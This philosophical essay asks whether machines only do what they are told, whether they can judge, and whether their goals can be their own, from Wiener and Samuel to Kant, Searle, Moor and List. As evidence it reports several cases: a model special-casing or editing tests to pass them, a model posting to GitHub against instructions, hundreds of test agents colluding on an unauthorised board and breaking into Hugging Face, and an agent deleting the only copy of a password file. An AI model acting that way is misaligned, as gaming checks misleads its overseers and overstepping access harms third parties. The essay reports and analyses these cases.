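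In Wiener's examples of what might go wrong, the machine pursues the goal it was given. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because it makes more bottles than anyone will buy. A military machine trains on war games whose rules for victory don't match what the country wants, and it recommends a policy that wins on points at the cost of national survival. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

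Wiener also argued that owners make conflicting demands of a slave, who must be intelligent enough to help them and also completely subservient. He suggested that a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome must often have controlled a less intelligent master. This is speculation about history, and it may not carry over to machines, because the slave had interests of his own before anyone enslaved him. Wiener did not show that a machine becomes less subservient simply by becoming more intelligent.

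Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the excerpts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that was not put in, apart from "an infrequent case of malfunctioning". He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe in magic, or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

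Both men could be right about the draughts program. When it gave up a piece to gain a better position, the sacrifice was a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, because it served the aim of winning that he had given the program. But he had not chosen the sacrifice and might not have understood it, which was Wiener's point. Samuel showed that an aim can come from the programmer, but he did not show that the programmer will foresee or approve of everything the machine does to achieve it, which is the assurance Wiener's factory owner needs.

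Burck reports another of Samuel's arguments. Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules, change how they modified them, and even design more powerful machines. But a machine could do none of this until someone had shown it how. That would require people to understand thinking better, and their ability to control the machine would grow with their understanding. He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

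This argument was plausible for programs like Samuel's, in which a person had to devise the features and the learning rule in detail, but it is much weaker for today's language models. In his 1959 paper, Samuel described a second approach, which was to start with a randomly connected network and train it through reward and punishment. He expected it to lead eventually to general-purpose learning machines but thought practical devices were a long way off. Language models are large artificial neural networks, so they are closer to this second approach than to his own programs. Their developers understand the training procedure, but they can produce new abilities by applying it at a larger scale without first understanding how those abilities work. Control therefore need not keep pace with capability in the way Samuel expected.

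Samuel never accepted Wiener's fears. Commenting on a 1952 paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and said that events had largely shown them to be unjustified. In one draft, he accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for "man's failings". The 1952 paper suggests that their views were closer than these remarks imply. Wiener wrote there that the danger of machines lay in human stupidity given material form, not in any independent will, and Samuel agreed. Neither man's argument depended on machines having wills, and a machine without a will can still do a great deal of unwanted work.

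### Three readings of "told"

To say that a computer does only what it is told may mean that people specified every step it takes, that everything it does can be traced to human choices, or that people intended everything it does. Separating these meanings makes the exchange easier to judge.

| Reading | Payroll program | Samuel's draughts program | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People specified every step | Yes | They wrote the learning procedure but not the final weights | They wrote the training software but not the rule behind each answer |
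| Every behaviour is traceable to human choices | Yes, often to a particular line | Yes, through the features, the fixed sign and the games played | Broadly yes, but rarely to a particular choice |
| People intended every behaviour | No, because programs have bugs | No, since it could play moves its author would not have chosen | No |

A language model runs on a processor that carries out instructions people wrote, as a defender of the first reading can point out. But those instructions mostly multiply and add numbers, and they are much the same whether the model is writing a poem or deleting a file. The difference comes from the weights and the text the model receives, and nobody specified the weights one by one. The claim that people specified every step is therefore true only of steps that do not explain the model's behaviour.

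The second reading holds up better. People chose the training data, the scoring and whether to release the model, and without those choices it would do nothing. This is one reason it can be fair to hold developers responsible. But being able to trace a machine's behaviour to human choices guarantees very little about what it will do. Much of what a child does can be traced to the choices of parents and teachers, but parents don't conclude that the child will do only what it is told. The chain of human choices is also longer for an AI agent than for a payroll program, because the agent reads web pages, files and sometimes messages from other agents while it works, and its developers have never seen most of them.

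The third reading, that computers do only what people intend, is false even for conventional programs, as the mistake in Lovelace's table shows. If true, it would be the reassuring one, because machines could then surprise people unpleasantly only by serving bad intentions.

The argument depends on shifting between these readings without saying so. Step 1 is most believable when it means that a machine's behaviour can be traced to human choices. Step 2, that a machine will have independent judgement only if someone deliberately gives it that, follows only if people intend everything they cause a machine to do. For example, a critic mentions an agent that deleted the wrong files. The defender correctly replies that people built the agent, trained it and set it running, then concludes that there is nothing to fear from machines as such. That conclusion requires people to have intended the deletion,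 and the reply shows only that they caused it.

### Behaviour nobody ordered

Bugs in old programs are enough to refute the third reading, but a defender may consider them a minor exception. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, trained models did more elaborate things that nobody had asked for.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in February 2025, sometimes cheated on programming tasks. Programmers test code by running it on sample inputs and comparing the results with the correct answers. According to Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's testing, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers without solving the general problem. Sometimes it changed the tests instead. It typically cheated after several attempts at a general solution had failed, and it often labelled the special cases in comments. Anthropic traced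 the behaviour to training, in which the model had earned high scores by passing tests. The behaviour therefore resulted from a scoring method that people had chosen, although they had wanted working code.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the model it had built for long tasks, whose internal use it suspended, had posted to public GitHub, a website where programmers share code, against its instructions. This model did not do what it was told in the most ordinary sense of the phrase, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had met the literal requirement that the tests should pass. This is the company's own account, but a company has little reason to invent such a failure in its own product.

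In the third case, in July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its findings the following month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers.

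The test was of hacking, so OpenAI had asked the agents to attack something, but it had not asked them to attack Hugging Face or to organise themselves. It later paused some of its training. METR's counts of agents and messages are firmer evidence than its account of the agents' motive, which is an interpretation of what they did and wrote. If that interpretation is right, the motive resembles the one behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating, because in both cases people used a score to represent what they wanted and the system worked to raise the score.

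These cases don't show how often such things happen. They became public because they were striking, and developers run their models an enormous number of times without comparable incidents. But a few well-documented cases are enough to disprove the claim that machines only ever do what people intend.

### Malfunctions and bad specifications

Samuel made an exception for malfunctions, and a modern defender of his view can say that all three cases are malfunctions. This defence depends on what "malfunction" means. In 1960 it could mean that a valve in the computer had failed, so that the machine did not carry out its program. Nobody has suggested that anything like this happened to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The processors did their arithmetic correctly, and training had made high-scoring behaviour more likely, as it normally does.

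The defender may instead use "malfunction" for anything a machine does that its makers did not want, which would include all three cases. But Samuel's claim would then mean only that machines do what people intend except when they don't. No evidence could count against it, and it couldn't reassure anyone. He also described malfunctions as infrequent, a prediction that needs its own evidence. Qu and colleagues' tests of coding agents make it hard to assume that prediction is right, though they did not measure ordinary use.

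A better reply is that the machines worked properly and people gave them bad specifications. Wiener's factory owner asked for as many bottles as possible when he wanted as many as he could sell. Anthropic rewarded passing tests when it wanted good code. On this view, the remedy is to say more carefully what we want. There is some evidence that this helps. In Qu and colleagues' paired scenarios, Claude Code stayed within bounds when the instructions specified what it could touch.

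The reply fits the GitHub case less well, because there the model already had an instruction and acted against it. A defender can say that the fault lay in training that did not make the model follow such instructions reliably, and this is probably true. But the "specification" now includes all the training data and scoring as well as the request, and nobody can read through all that and find the fault, as a careful reader can find the faulty line in Lovelace's table. Developers can change the training and test the model again, but they learn whether the new specification is good mainly by watching what the model does. OpenAI's tests before release missed the failures that led it to suspend its model.

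In the Hugging Face case, the agents' interest in the scoring may have been a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, derived from the task OpenAI had set them. If so, a defender can fairly say that the incident gives no evidence of a machine with ends of its own. But a subsidiary intention can still lead to a break-in at another company, and this one was no less harmful to Hugging Face because it began with an ordinary test.

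Blaming bad specifications therefore preserves the claim that people are the source of what machines do, but it undermines the word "deliberately" in step 2. If a mistake in the training or the request can produce conduct that nobody ordered, people can give a machine unwanted discretion without deciding to. Anthropic did not decide that Claude 3.7 Sonnet should judge when to stop looking for a real solution, but for a time the model made that choice when writing its users' code.

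## Whether a machine can judge or only calculate

Several philosophers and computer scientists hold that judging is different from calculating and that computers only calculate. On their view, a machine would lack independent judgement no matter how many decisions people handed to it. They would object to saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged when to stop looking for a real solution, though the word seems natural there.

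### Kant's regress

Immanuel Kant raised the underlying problem in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He described judgement as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule, and he argued that no rule can supply this ability. Suppose a hospital requires its staff to report every serious injury, and a nurse sees a patient with a deep cut. The hospital can add a rule that a cut is serious if it needs stitches, but then the nurse has to tell whether this cut needs stitches. A third rule would leave the same problem, so at some point someone must see that a rule fits without consulting another one. Kant concluded that people can practise judgement, and sharpen it with examples, but cannot learn it as a set of rules. A doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them.

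A payroll program can apply an overtime rule without judgement because a clerk has already decided questions such as whether an hour spent on call counts as work. The program only has to compare numbers. It therefore doesn't escape the regress, which remains a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a machine to deal with unsorted cases by explicit rules alone.

The regress is a much weaker objection to trained models. A model that sorts photographs of injuries learns what counts as "serious" from thousands of examples that doctors have classified, rather than from a definition. This is closer to the practice Kant recommended than to the rules he thought insufficient. The model's calculations still follow the rules of arithmetic, but a brain presumably follows physical laws in much the same way. If following such laws ruled out judgement, it would rule out human judgement too. The regress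 shows that something has to classify cases without a further rule, but not that only a person can do so, or that a trained model does it well.

### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the question through ELIZA, a chatbot he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. *The Limits of Computation* explains that ELIZA scanned each typed sentence for keywords and used simple patterns to turn it into a reply, often a question. If a user wrote about "everybody", it might ask "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it.

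In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding from choosing. The Social Science Research Council, in its summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes deciding as a computation that someone can ultimately program, and choosing as the product of judgement, which can take in emotions and other things that are not mathematical. His case against giving computers certain tasks runs roughly as follows:

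1. A computer acquires its knowledge through a history unlike any human being's.
2. Its intelligence will therefore always be alien to some human concerns.
3. A decision about those concerns is acceptable only if it rests on an understanding of them.
4. So people should not give computers such decisions, even if the computers would sometimes decide correctly.

None of this requires computers to be stupid. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to a hostile review, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain.

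John McCarthy, a founder of AI research who reviewed Joseph Weizenbaum's book, had challenged Weizenbaum to name something a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer. In the book, Weizenbaum calls the question a "monstrous obscenity", which does not answer it. But his argument does suggest an answer, which is that a judge has learned what shame or the loss of liberty means by living among people, and a description may not convey all of it.

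The philosopher James Moor attacked the third premise in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), arguing that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community, and a computer that never catches an infection may still be good at choosing treatments. Moor also pointed out that the "bases" of a decision could mean either the machine's internal workings or the reasons it can give. A machine with very strange workings might still give excellent legal reasons.

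Weizenbaum could answer that sentencing differs from prescribing because the fairness of a sentence may depend partly on what it is like to serve, while an antibiotic kills bacteria regardless of how anyone feels about it. This distinction is reasonable, and it makes the first premise more important. A computer in 1976 had only the information programmers had typed in. A language model has learned from a vast amount of writing about shame and prison, although it has experienced neither. The dispute between Weizenbaum and McCarthy now depends largely on whether so much second-hand testimony is enough.

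### Skill without rules

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts are not unconsciously following rules they once learned. A learner may change gear at a set speed, but an experienced driver sees what the road requires. Dreyfus thought that to match this skill, a program would need an explicit statement of every relevant fact, rules for deciding which facts were relevant, and rules for applying those rules, which is Kant's regress again. He concluded that further significant progress in AI was extremely unlikely.

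Moor accepted that people can understand something without any sense of having analysed it, but not that computers therefore cannot do the same. His example was the remark that Christopher Columbus had "global recognition which no computer has ever had", where a listener grasps both meanings at once. Moor replied that a process can look ruleless at one level and be lawful at another, so a computer might one day carry out the processes that people are unaware of.

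Something like this has happened. Nobody wrote rules for puns into today's language models, yet they can explain Moor's. Dreyfus was largely right about programs made of explicit rules, but he underestimated how much progress researchers could make by other means. He also held that things matter to people because people have bodies and needs, and language models have neither. That may be a real difference, but it no longer justifies predicting confidently that machines will fail at any particular task.

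### The Chinese Room and Smith's reckoning

John Searle was willing to suppose that a machine performed perfectly. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English, though he knew no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The people outside think that they are corresponding with a fluent speaker, but he understands nothing. Searle later set out the argument in steps:

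1. A program works only on the form of symbols.
2. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things.
3. Working on form alone is not enough to produce content.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. Some critics reply that Searle is only a component, like a single brain cell, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he would then contain the whole system but still not understand a word. Critics respond that the memorised program might understand Chinese even though the man running it does not. Neither side has a test that the other accepts.

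People outside Searle's Chinese Room receive the same answers whether or not he is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* uses "weak AI" for the view that machines can act intelligently and "strong AI" for the view that such action can be real intelligence. Searle rejected only strong AI. If judging requires understanding and he is right, no computer judges merely by running a program. But a machine that understands nothing could still settle cases nobody foresaw, which is all that discretion requires, so the Chinese Room is no reason to worry less about what machines will do.

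The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith connected judgement more closely with conduct. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he called what computers do "reckoning" and reserved "judgment" for thought that is committed to the world it is about. A system that judges must distinguish its picture of a thing from the thing itself, and must care when the two differ. If a clerk files an X-ray under the wrong patient's name, a program may read the image accurately but report the findings under that name. A radiologist with good judgement may notice that the image shows every rib, although the named patient had one removed years ago, and call to check.

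Smith thought that the AI of his day had nothing like this commitment, though he did not claim that no machine could ever judge. He feared that people would rely on reckoning where the situation called for judgement. His account is harder to apply than it appears, because "care" could mean checking for errors and correcting them, or an attitude behind the checking. Many machines already check and correct to some extent. If Smith also requires the attitude, he faces Searle's difficulty that two systems could behave identically although only one of them judged.

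### Judgement shown in performance

Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires does have them, and that there is no further, hidden fact about whether it "really" does. His example was a chess computer. An engineer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from what its programmers designed it to do (the design stance). In practice, an opponent does better to treat it as wanting to win and knowing where the pieces are, and then ask which move would be rational. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

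The stance may attribute beliefs to too many things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives McCarthy's example of a thermostat with dry ice beside its sensor, which "takes" the room to be colder than it is and mistakenly turns on the furnace. It also quotes Searle's remark that even water flowing downhill seems to look ingeniously for the easiest route. Dennett could reply that physics predicts the water well, so talk of its desires adds nothing. The chess computer is different because its opponent can hardly predict it without the stance. On this view, having beliefs or making judgements is a matter of degree, and the thermostat barely does either.

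Moor took a similar approach to decisions. Tossing a coin counts as making a decision in a narrow sense, but in a broad sense deciding includes finding the options and weighing them. Weizenbaum had written that computers merely "flip coins in much more sophisticated ways", but Moor thought Samuel's draughts program plainly made decisions in the broad sense. He thought its competence was an empirical question, to be judged mainly by its record and the reasons it could offer.

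How much weight a record or a set of reasons deserves as evidence depends on how clear the standards are. A bet on a horse either wins or loses, so a long enough record shows whether the bettor is any good, even if nobody hears the reasons. A professor's grades are harder to classify as right or wrong, so people examine the professor's reasons. Moor's example of a machine that worked under such fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It had over 200 rules and could show a doctor which of them had led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommended treatments acceptable in 75% of cases.

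Moor's second kind of evidence has become less reliable since then. MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it had actually used. When a language model explains an answer, it produces more text by the same process that produced the answer, with no guarantee that this text describes what led to the answer. Where standards are fuzzy and reasons matter most, machines now give reasons much more fluently, but people have less ground for trusting them. Performance still counts as evidence, but ELIZA showed that a short encounter can mislead, so it should be judged over a longer record.

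### The accounts applied to the four test cases

Searle's and Weizenbaum's accounts treat the thermostat, the route planner, the draughts program and the coding agent alike. Searle would say that none of them understands anything by running a program, and Weizenbaum would say that they can decide but not choose. The other accounts distinguish between these systems.

| Case | Kant's regress and Dreyfus | Smith | Dennett and Moor |
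|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One explicit rule, no skill | It cannot tell a cold sensor from a cold room | The intentional stance adds almost nothing, and the device weighs no options |
| Route planner | Explicit rules, with a map that people have already sorted into roads | It will send a driver over a collapsed bridge that is still on its map | It decides in Moor's broad sense, under a clear standard |
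| Draughts program | Learned weights on features that Samuel listed | It reckons well in a game where the board is all there is to know | It is a clear case of a decision maker |
| Coding agent | It handles unsorted requests without a rule for each | It can inspect files and correct itself, but does so unreliably | The stance is hard to avoid, and its record shows poor judgement about limits |

For the coding agent that deleted the only copy of a password file, the choice of account makes little difference to the outcome. Smith might say that it reckoned where the task needed judgement, because it did not first find out whether a live system might be lost. Moor might say that it judged badly. On either account, the agent decided which files to delete. It had discretion even though it lacked judgement in Smith's sense, and that lack made the discretion more dangerous.

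### Experts against formulas

Evidence that calculation can outperform expert judgement predates most of this philosophy. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the forecasts of experienced professionals with those of a simple statistical formula. The forecasts covered questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would succeed in training. In nearly every study, the formula did at least as well as the professionals.

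Later research broadly confirmed this. Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Experts often did equally well, but they were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Formulas did better partly because they weigh the same facts the same way every time, unlike a tired or distracted person.

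These results count against the idea that weighing considerations is beyond calculation. But people had already chosen which facts the formula would weigh and which outcome it should predict. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that people are good at picking out the relevant factors and poor at combining them. Meehl himself described a case that a formula would get wrong, in which it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would ignore the formula. Recognising that the usual rule does not apply is very close to what Kant meant by judgement. But experts who are allowed to override a formula tend to find too many exceptions, which often makes them less accurate.

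Some formulas do not deserve the confidence people place in them. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether someone will reoffend. It has not been especially accurate, and it was more likely to wrongly rate black people as high risk and white people as low risk. Its owner rejects many of the criticisms, and the dispute depends largely on what counts as fair. A formula cannot settle that, because people have to decide which mistakes are worse before they can judge how well it performs.

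### Research agents that could execute but not judge

Meehl's formulas worked on questions that people had already framed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions where framing is much of the work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model was built for. An agent running the model Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 in model credit and further credit for experiments. The original researchers then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

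The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People patched one fault in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite, but they did not help with the experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Yet the original researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

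The agents began with hypotheses much like those the researchers had first tried, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. It saw some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent found that a few signals inside a model did not work and concluded that no such signal would, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

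The most informative result is how the agents handled criticism. A separate copy of the agent reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later considered decisive, such as hand-picked examples, but included them in a long list of minor complaints. The agents gave all the complaints similar weight and added caveats when they needed to start again. In Kant's terms, they had the rules of good research and could state which ones they had broken, but they could not tell which breach mattered.

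Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers may also have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had spent months on their own approaches. Anonymous reviewers would have brought other problems. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees assess the same set of papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, so human judgement under fuzzy standards is unreliable too. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

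The experiment supports a distinction between judgement and execution, since the same agents were very good at execution and poor at judgement. It does not support the claim that machines cannot judge. The agents failed as a hasty doctoral student might, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to blame poor judgement, a lack of creativity or a habit of fixating on one idea. The agents also had a great deal of discretion throughout. They were supposed to explore for 48 hours before writing, but could start sooner if another copy of the model judged that they had explored enough.

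### Judgements that ought to stay with people

Someone can think that machines judge well and still want people to make certain decisions. Weizenbaum confirmed in his reply to McCarthy that this was a main point of his book. McCarthy saw no objection to psychotherapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomies also "cure" some disorders, and he feared that patients who confided in a machine would come to see themselves as objects. That fear is partly a prediction about patients, which researchers could test.

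Susienka's argument does not depend on such effects. She considers decisions by people who already have duties to those affected, such as a judge's duties to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient. She argues that someone about to spend life in prison or lose insurance cover for a life-saving treatment is owed "recognition respect", which means that whoever decides must take seriously that this is a human being with a life at stake. She calls this bearing the moral weight. If no one does, the decision wrongs the person even when it is correct and human experts would have agreed with it. Handing the decision over also harms those who do so, because they give up responsibility for one another and lose practice in exercising it. Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public debate should settle which.

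A defendant might reasonably prefer an accurate machine to a judge who bears the moral weight of the sentence but gets it wrong. Susienka's argument shows that something valuable is lost when a machine decides, but not that this loss always matters more than accuracy. A human decision does not guarantee that anyone bears that weight, since a judge who simply adopts the computer's score bears no more of it than the computer does. Susienka notes that COMPAS was meant to be one aid among several, but in practice has often become the whole basis of the decision.

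Moor would weigh such losses case by case. He rejected a general rule that computers should never make decisions that people want to make, because saving many more lives would be a powerful reason to let a computer decide. He even rejected the rule that people must always be able to override a computer. If computers drove far more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever people took over, he thought there would be a good case for not letting people take over. He would always forbid only one thing, which is letting computers decide what our basic goals and values should be, including the priorities among them.

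He thought this would not restrict computers much, because people rarely change their basic goals. But ordinary decisions also involve priorities among values. Susienka's example is a program that rates loan applicants. A bank can set it to predict as accurately as possible, or to avoid risky borrowers even if that means turning away some safe ones. If the bank left that setting to the program, the program would decide how much unfairness to applicants to accept in order to protect the bank's money.

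## Whether a machine's goals could be its own

A bank that lets its loan program choose between accuracy and caution has handed over an important decision, but the program still rates applicants on the bank's behalf. To think for itself in the strong sense, a machine would also need its own goals. Samuel thought no machine could have them, because he attributed any intentions a machine seemed to have to its programmer. Whether his argument succeeds depends on what makes a goal one's own, and philosophers disagree about that even for people.

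### Four accounts of having an end of one's own

Suppose Maria is a doctor whose parents had wanted her to go into medicine since she was born. There are at least four ways to decide whether curing patients is her own goal or only her parents'.

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant held that a will is autonomous when it follows a law it gives itself, meaning a principle that a person's own reason could accept for everyone. A will that takes its principle from a craving or a fear of punishment is not autonomous. He later added that other people can force someone to act in ways that serve an end, but cannot force anyone to have that end. Maria's parents could have pushed her through medical school, but only she could adopt their aim. On this account, the aim is fully hers if she pursues it because she recognises that sick people ought to have help, and not merely because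 she longs for her parents' approval.

Harry Frankfurt proposed a test that doesn't depend on a moral law in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires, and they also have desires about which of their desires should move them to act. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and doesn't want to act on it, so when it moves him to take the drug, he acts against his will. The other is glad to have it. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that never cares which of its desires moves it to act, and he included animals and very young children. By this test, Maria's goal is her own if she wants her desire to cure patients to guide her. Critics asked why a desire about desires should represent a person any better than an ordinary desire does, and whether it would also have to be endorsed by a further desire. Frankfurt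 answered that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire.

Alfred Mele objected that someone could pass Frankfurt's test with values that are not her own. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he described two equally talented philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because of values she has developed over many years, while Beth cares about other things as well. Their dean, who wants more work from Beth, hires brainwashers, who erase her competing values overnight and implant Ann's. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and, on reflection, is glad to be. Mele judged that the new values are not her own, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to assess them and she can't now get rid of them. On a historical account like this, Maria's case depends on whether her parents encouraged her or conditioned her so thoroughly that she could never doubt them.

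Derk Pereboom put manipulation to a more radical use in *Living without Free Will* (2001). Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons, acting on desires he endorses, in each of four cases:

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain from moment to moment and make him reason selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists program him at the start of his life so that he usually reasons selfishly.
3. His family and community train him to reason that way when he is too young to resist.
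4. He grows up normally, in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

Pereboom argued that Plum is not to blame in case 1 and that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next, so he is not to blame in case 4 either. Michael McKenna replied in 2008 that someone who starts with the ordinary murderer, and sees no reason to excuse him, can work backwards through the cases and see no reason to excuse the manipulated Plum either. The argument concerns blame, and perhaps a goal can be someone's own even if that person doesn't deserve blame for acting on it. The cases are still a problem for anyone who says that implanted goals aren't a person's own, because it is hard to say where implanting ends and upbringing begins.

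On the biological account, only things that maintain themselves have goals of their own. A bacterium builds its own membrane and takes in the sugar it needs to keep doing so, and if it stops, it dies. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium in a way that nothing is good for a hammer. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply three conditions from this tradition to language models. An agent must produce itself as an individual, generate its own norms or goals, and be the lasting source of its interaction with its surroundings. They conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. The model's activity didn't produce it and doesn't directly affect it. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", but they reject the idea that the risks of such systems would fade if people stopped mistaking them for minds.

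Maria can have ends because she is alive, but that does little to show whether this end is hers or her parents'. People also pursue ends that work against their own survival, as hunger strikers do. Defenders of the biological account can say that such ends grew out of a living creature's needs, but then they have to explain why an end that no longer serves survival still requires a body that is trying to survive.

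### The argument from design

Samuel's view has more recent defenders. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, holds that an AI shows only "the intentionality and priorities of its programmers" unless it is a self-maintaining system. Without that exception, the argument is short:

1. Designers set every goal a machine has.
2. A goal that someone else set is not one's own.
3. So no machine has a goal of its own.

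People choose a thermostat's goal, but it is doubtful that they choose all of a trained model's goals. Although Anthropic wanted working code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes tried to make the tests pass by any means. If that tendency amounted to a goal, nobody chose it. That doesn't make it the model's own, since an accidental craving can be as alien to an addict as one implanted by a brainwasher. Unplanned goals therefore undermine the argument that a machine's goals can't be its own because people chose them, but they don't prove that the goals are its own.

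Step 2 faces a parity objection. Maria did not choose her genes, her first language, or parents who beamed whenever she picked up a toy stethoscope. If a goal stops being one's own because it came from outside, then Maria's goal is not her own, and neither is anyone else's. Bruiger himself thinks programmers could pass their values to a truly autonomous AI only in the limited way that adults pass values to children.

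A defender may answer that designers have plans for their machines, whereas genes have none for Maria. But her parents had plans for her too, and nobody concludes from this alone that her interest in medicine is fake. Another of Mele's cases fits machines better than Beth's does. A goddess, Diana, assembles a zygote in a world where earlier causes determine everything, and she arranges its atoms so that the adult, Ernie, will do one particular thing thirty years later. Ernie grows up and deliberates like anyone else. Unlike Beth, he has no earlier values to erase, and neither does a language model, whose weights are random before training. Some people feel that Diana's plan makes Ernie's goals hers. But an identical zygote that formed by chance in the same world would grow into a man with the same thoughts and choices, and it is hard to see why only one of the two men should have goals of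 his own.

The best reply to the parity objection is that people can revise the goals they were given. At thirty, Maria can ask whether medicine is worth devoting her life to and leave it for carpentry. Genes and upbringing also shaped the mind she does this with, so the reply can't depend on her having created her own capacity for revision, and it doesn't need to. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that if free will required control over everything that formed one's character, nobody could have it, and that judges don't require such control before they hold people responsible.

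If Maria's capacity to revise her ends can come from outside, so can a machine's. A defender who relies on this reply has therefore given up the claim that a machine's ends can never be its own, and now claims only that machines can't yet do what Maria can.

### Whether a model could revise its goals

Within a conversation, a language model can argue against a value it usually defends or drop a plan in favour of a better one. But the conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so it starts the next one with the same tendencies. An agent that saves notes between sessions can carry a decision into later sessions, unless someone deletes the notes. Changing the weights takes further training, which developers control.

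These are limits of present products more than limits in principle. A company could let a model choose the examples for its own next round of training. The model's existing tendencies would steer its choices, just as Maria's upbringing steers hers. A person with severe amnesia might also lose each new resolution by morning, but we wouldn't usually say her goals belong to someone else.

Self-modification is not enough to make a machine's goals its own. Samuel's draughts program replaced features and reversed their signs during practice, but it had no means of questioning the aim of winning. A model that rewrote its own weights to raise a score would be in the same position. Maria can find a reason against the aim itself and then act on it. A model can certainly write down such a reason, since its training text is full of people doing so. Experiments are needed to show whether the reason would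 change what the model does afterwards, but so far they have mostly examined something simpler.

### Free will and agency in recent philosophy

List proposes three conditions for free will in an AI system. The system must act towards goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires. It must have alternatives to choose from. And its beliefs and goals must control what it does, so that it would not have taken the action without them and would take it again in similar circumstances with them. List thinks people are wrong to look for free will in unpredictability or some mysterious inner property.

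The second condition looks impossible for a computer to meet, because its next step follows from its present state. List replies that this is true only at the finest level of description, which covers every operation in every circuit. At the level of goals and options, many different detailed states count as the same state, and they can lead to different actions. He thinks this is the relevant level for people too. When we explain a vote by saying that the voter preferred one party to another, we assume that the voter could have chosen either.

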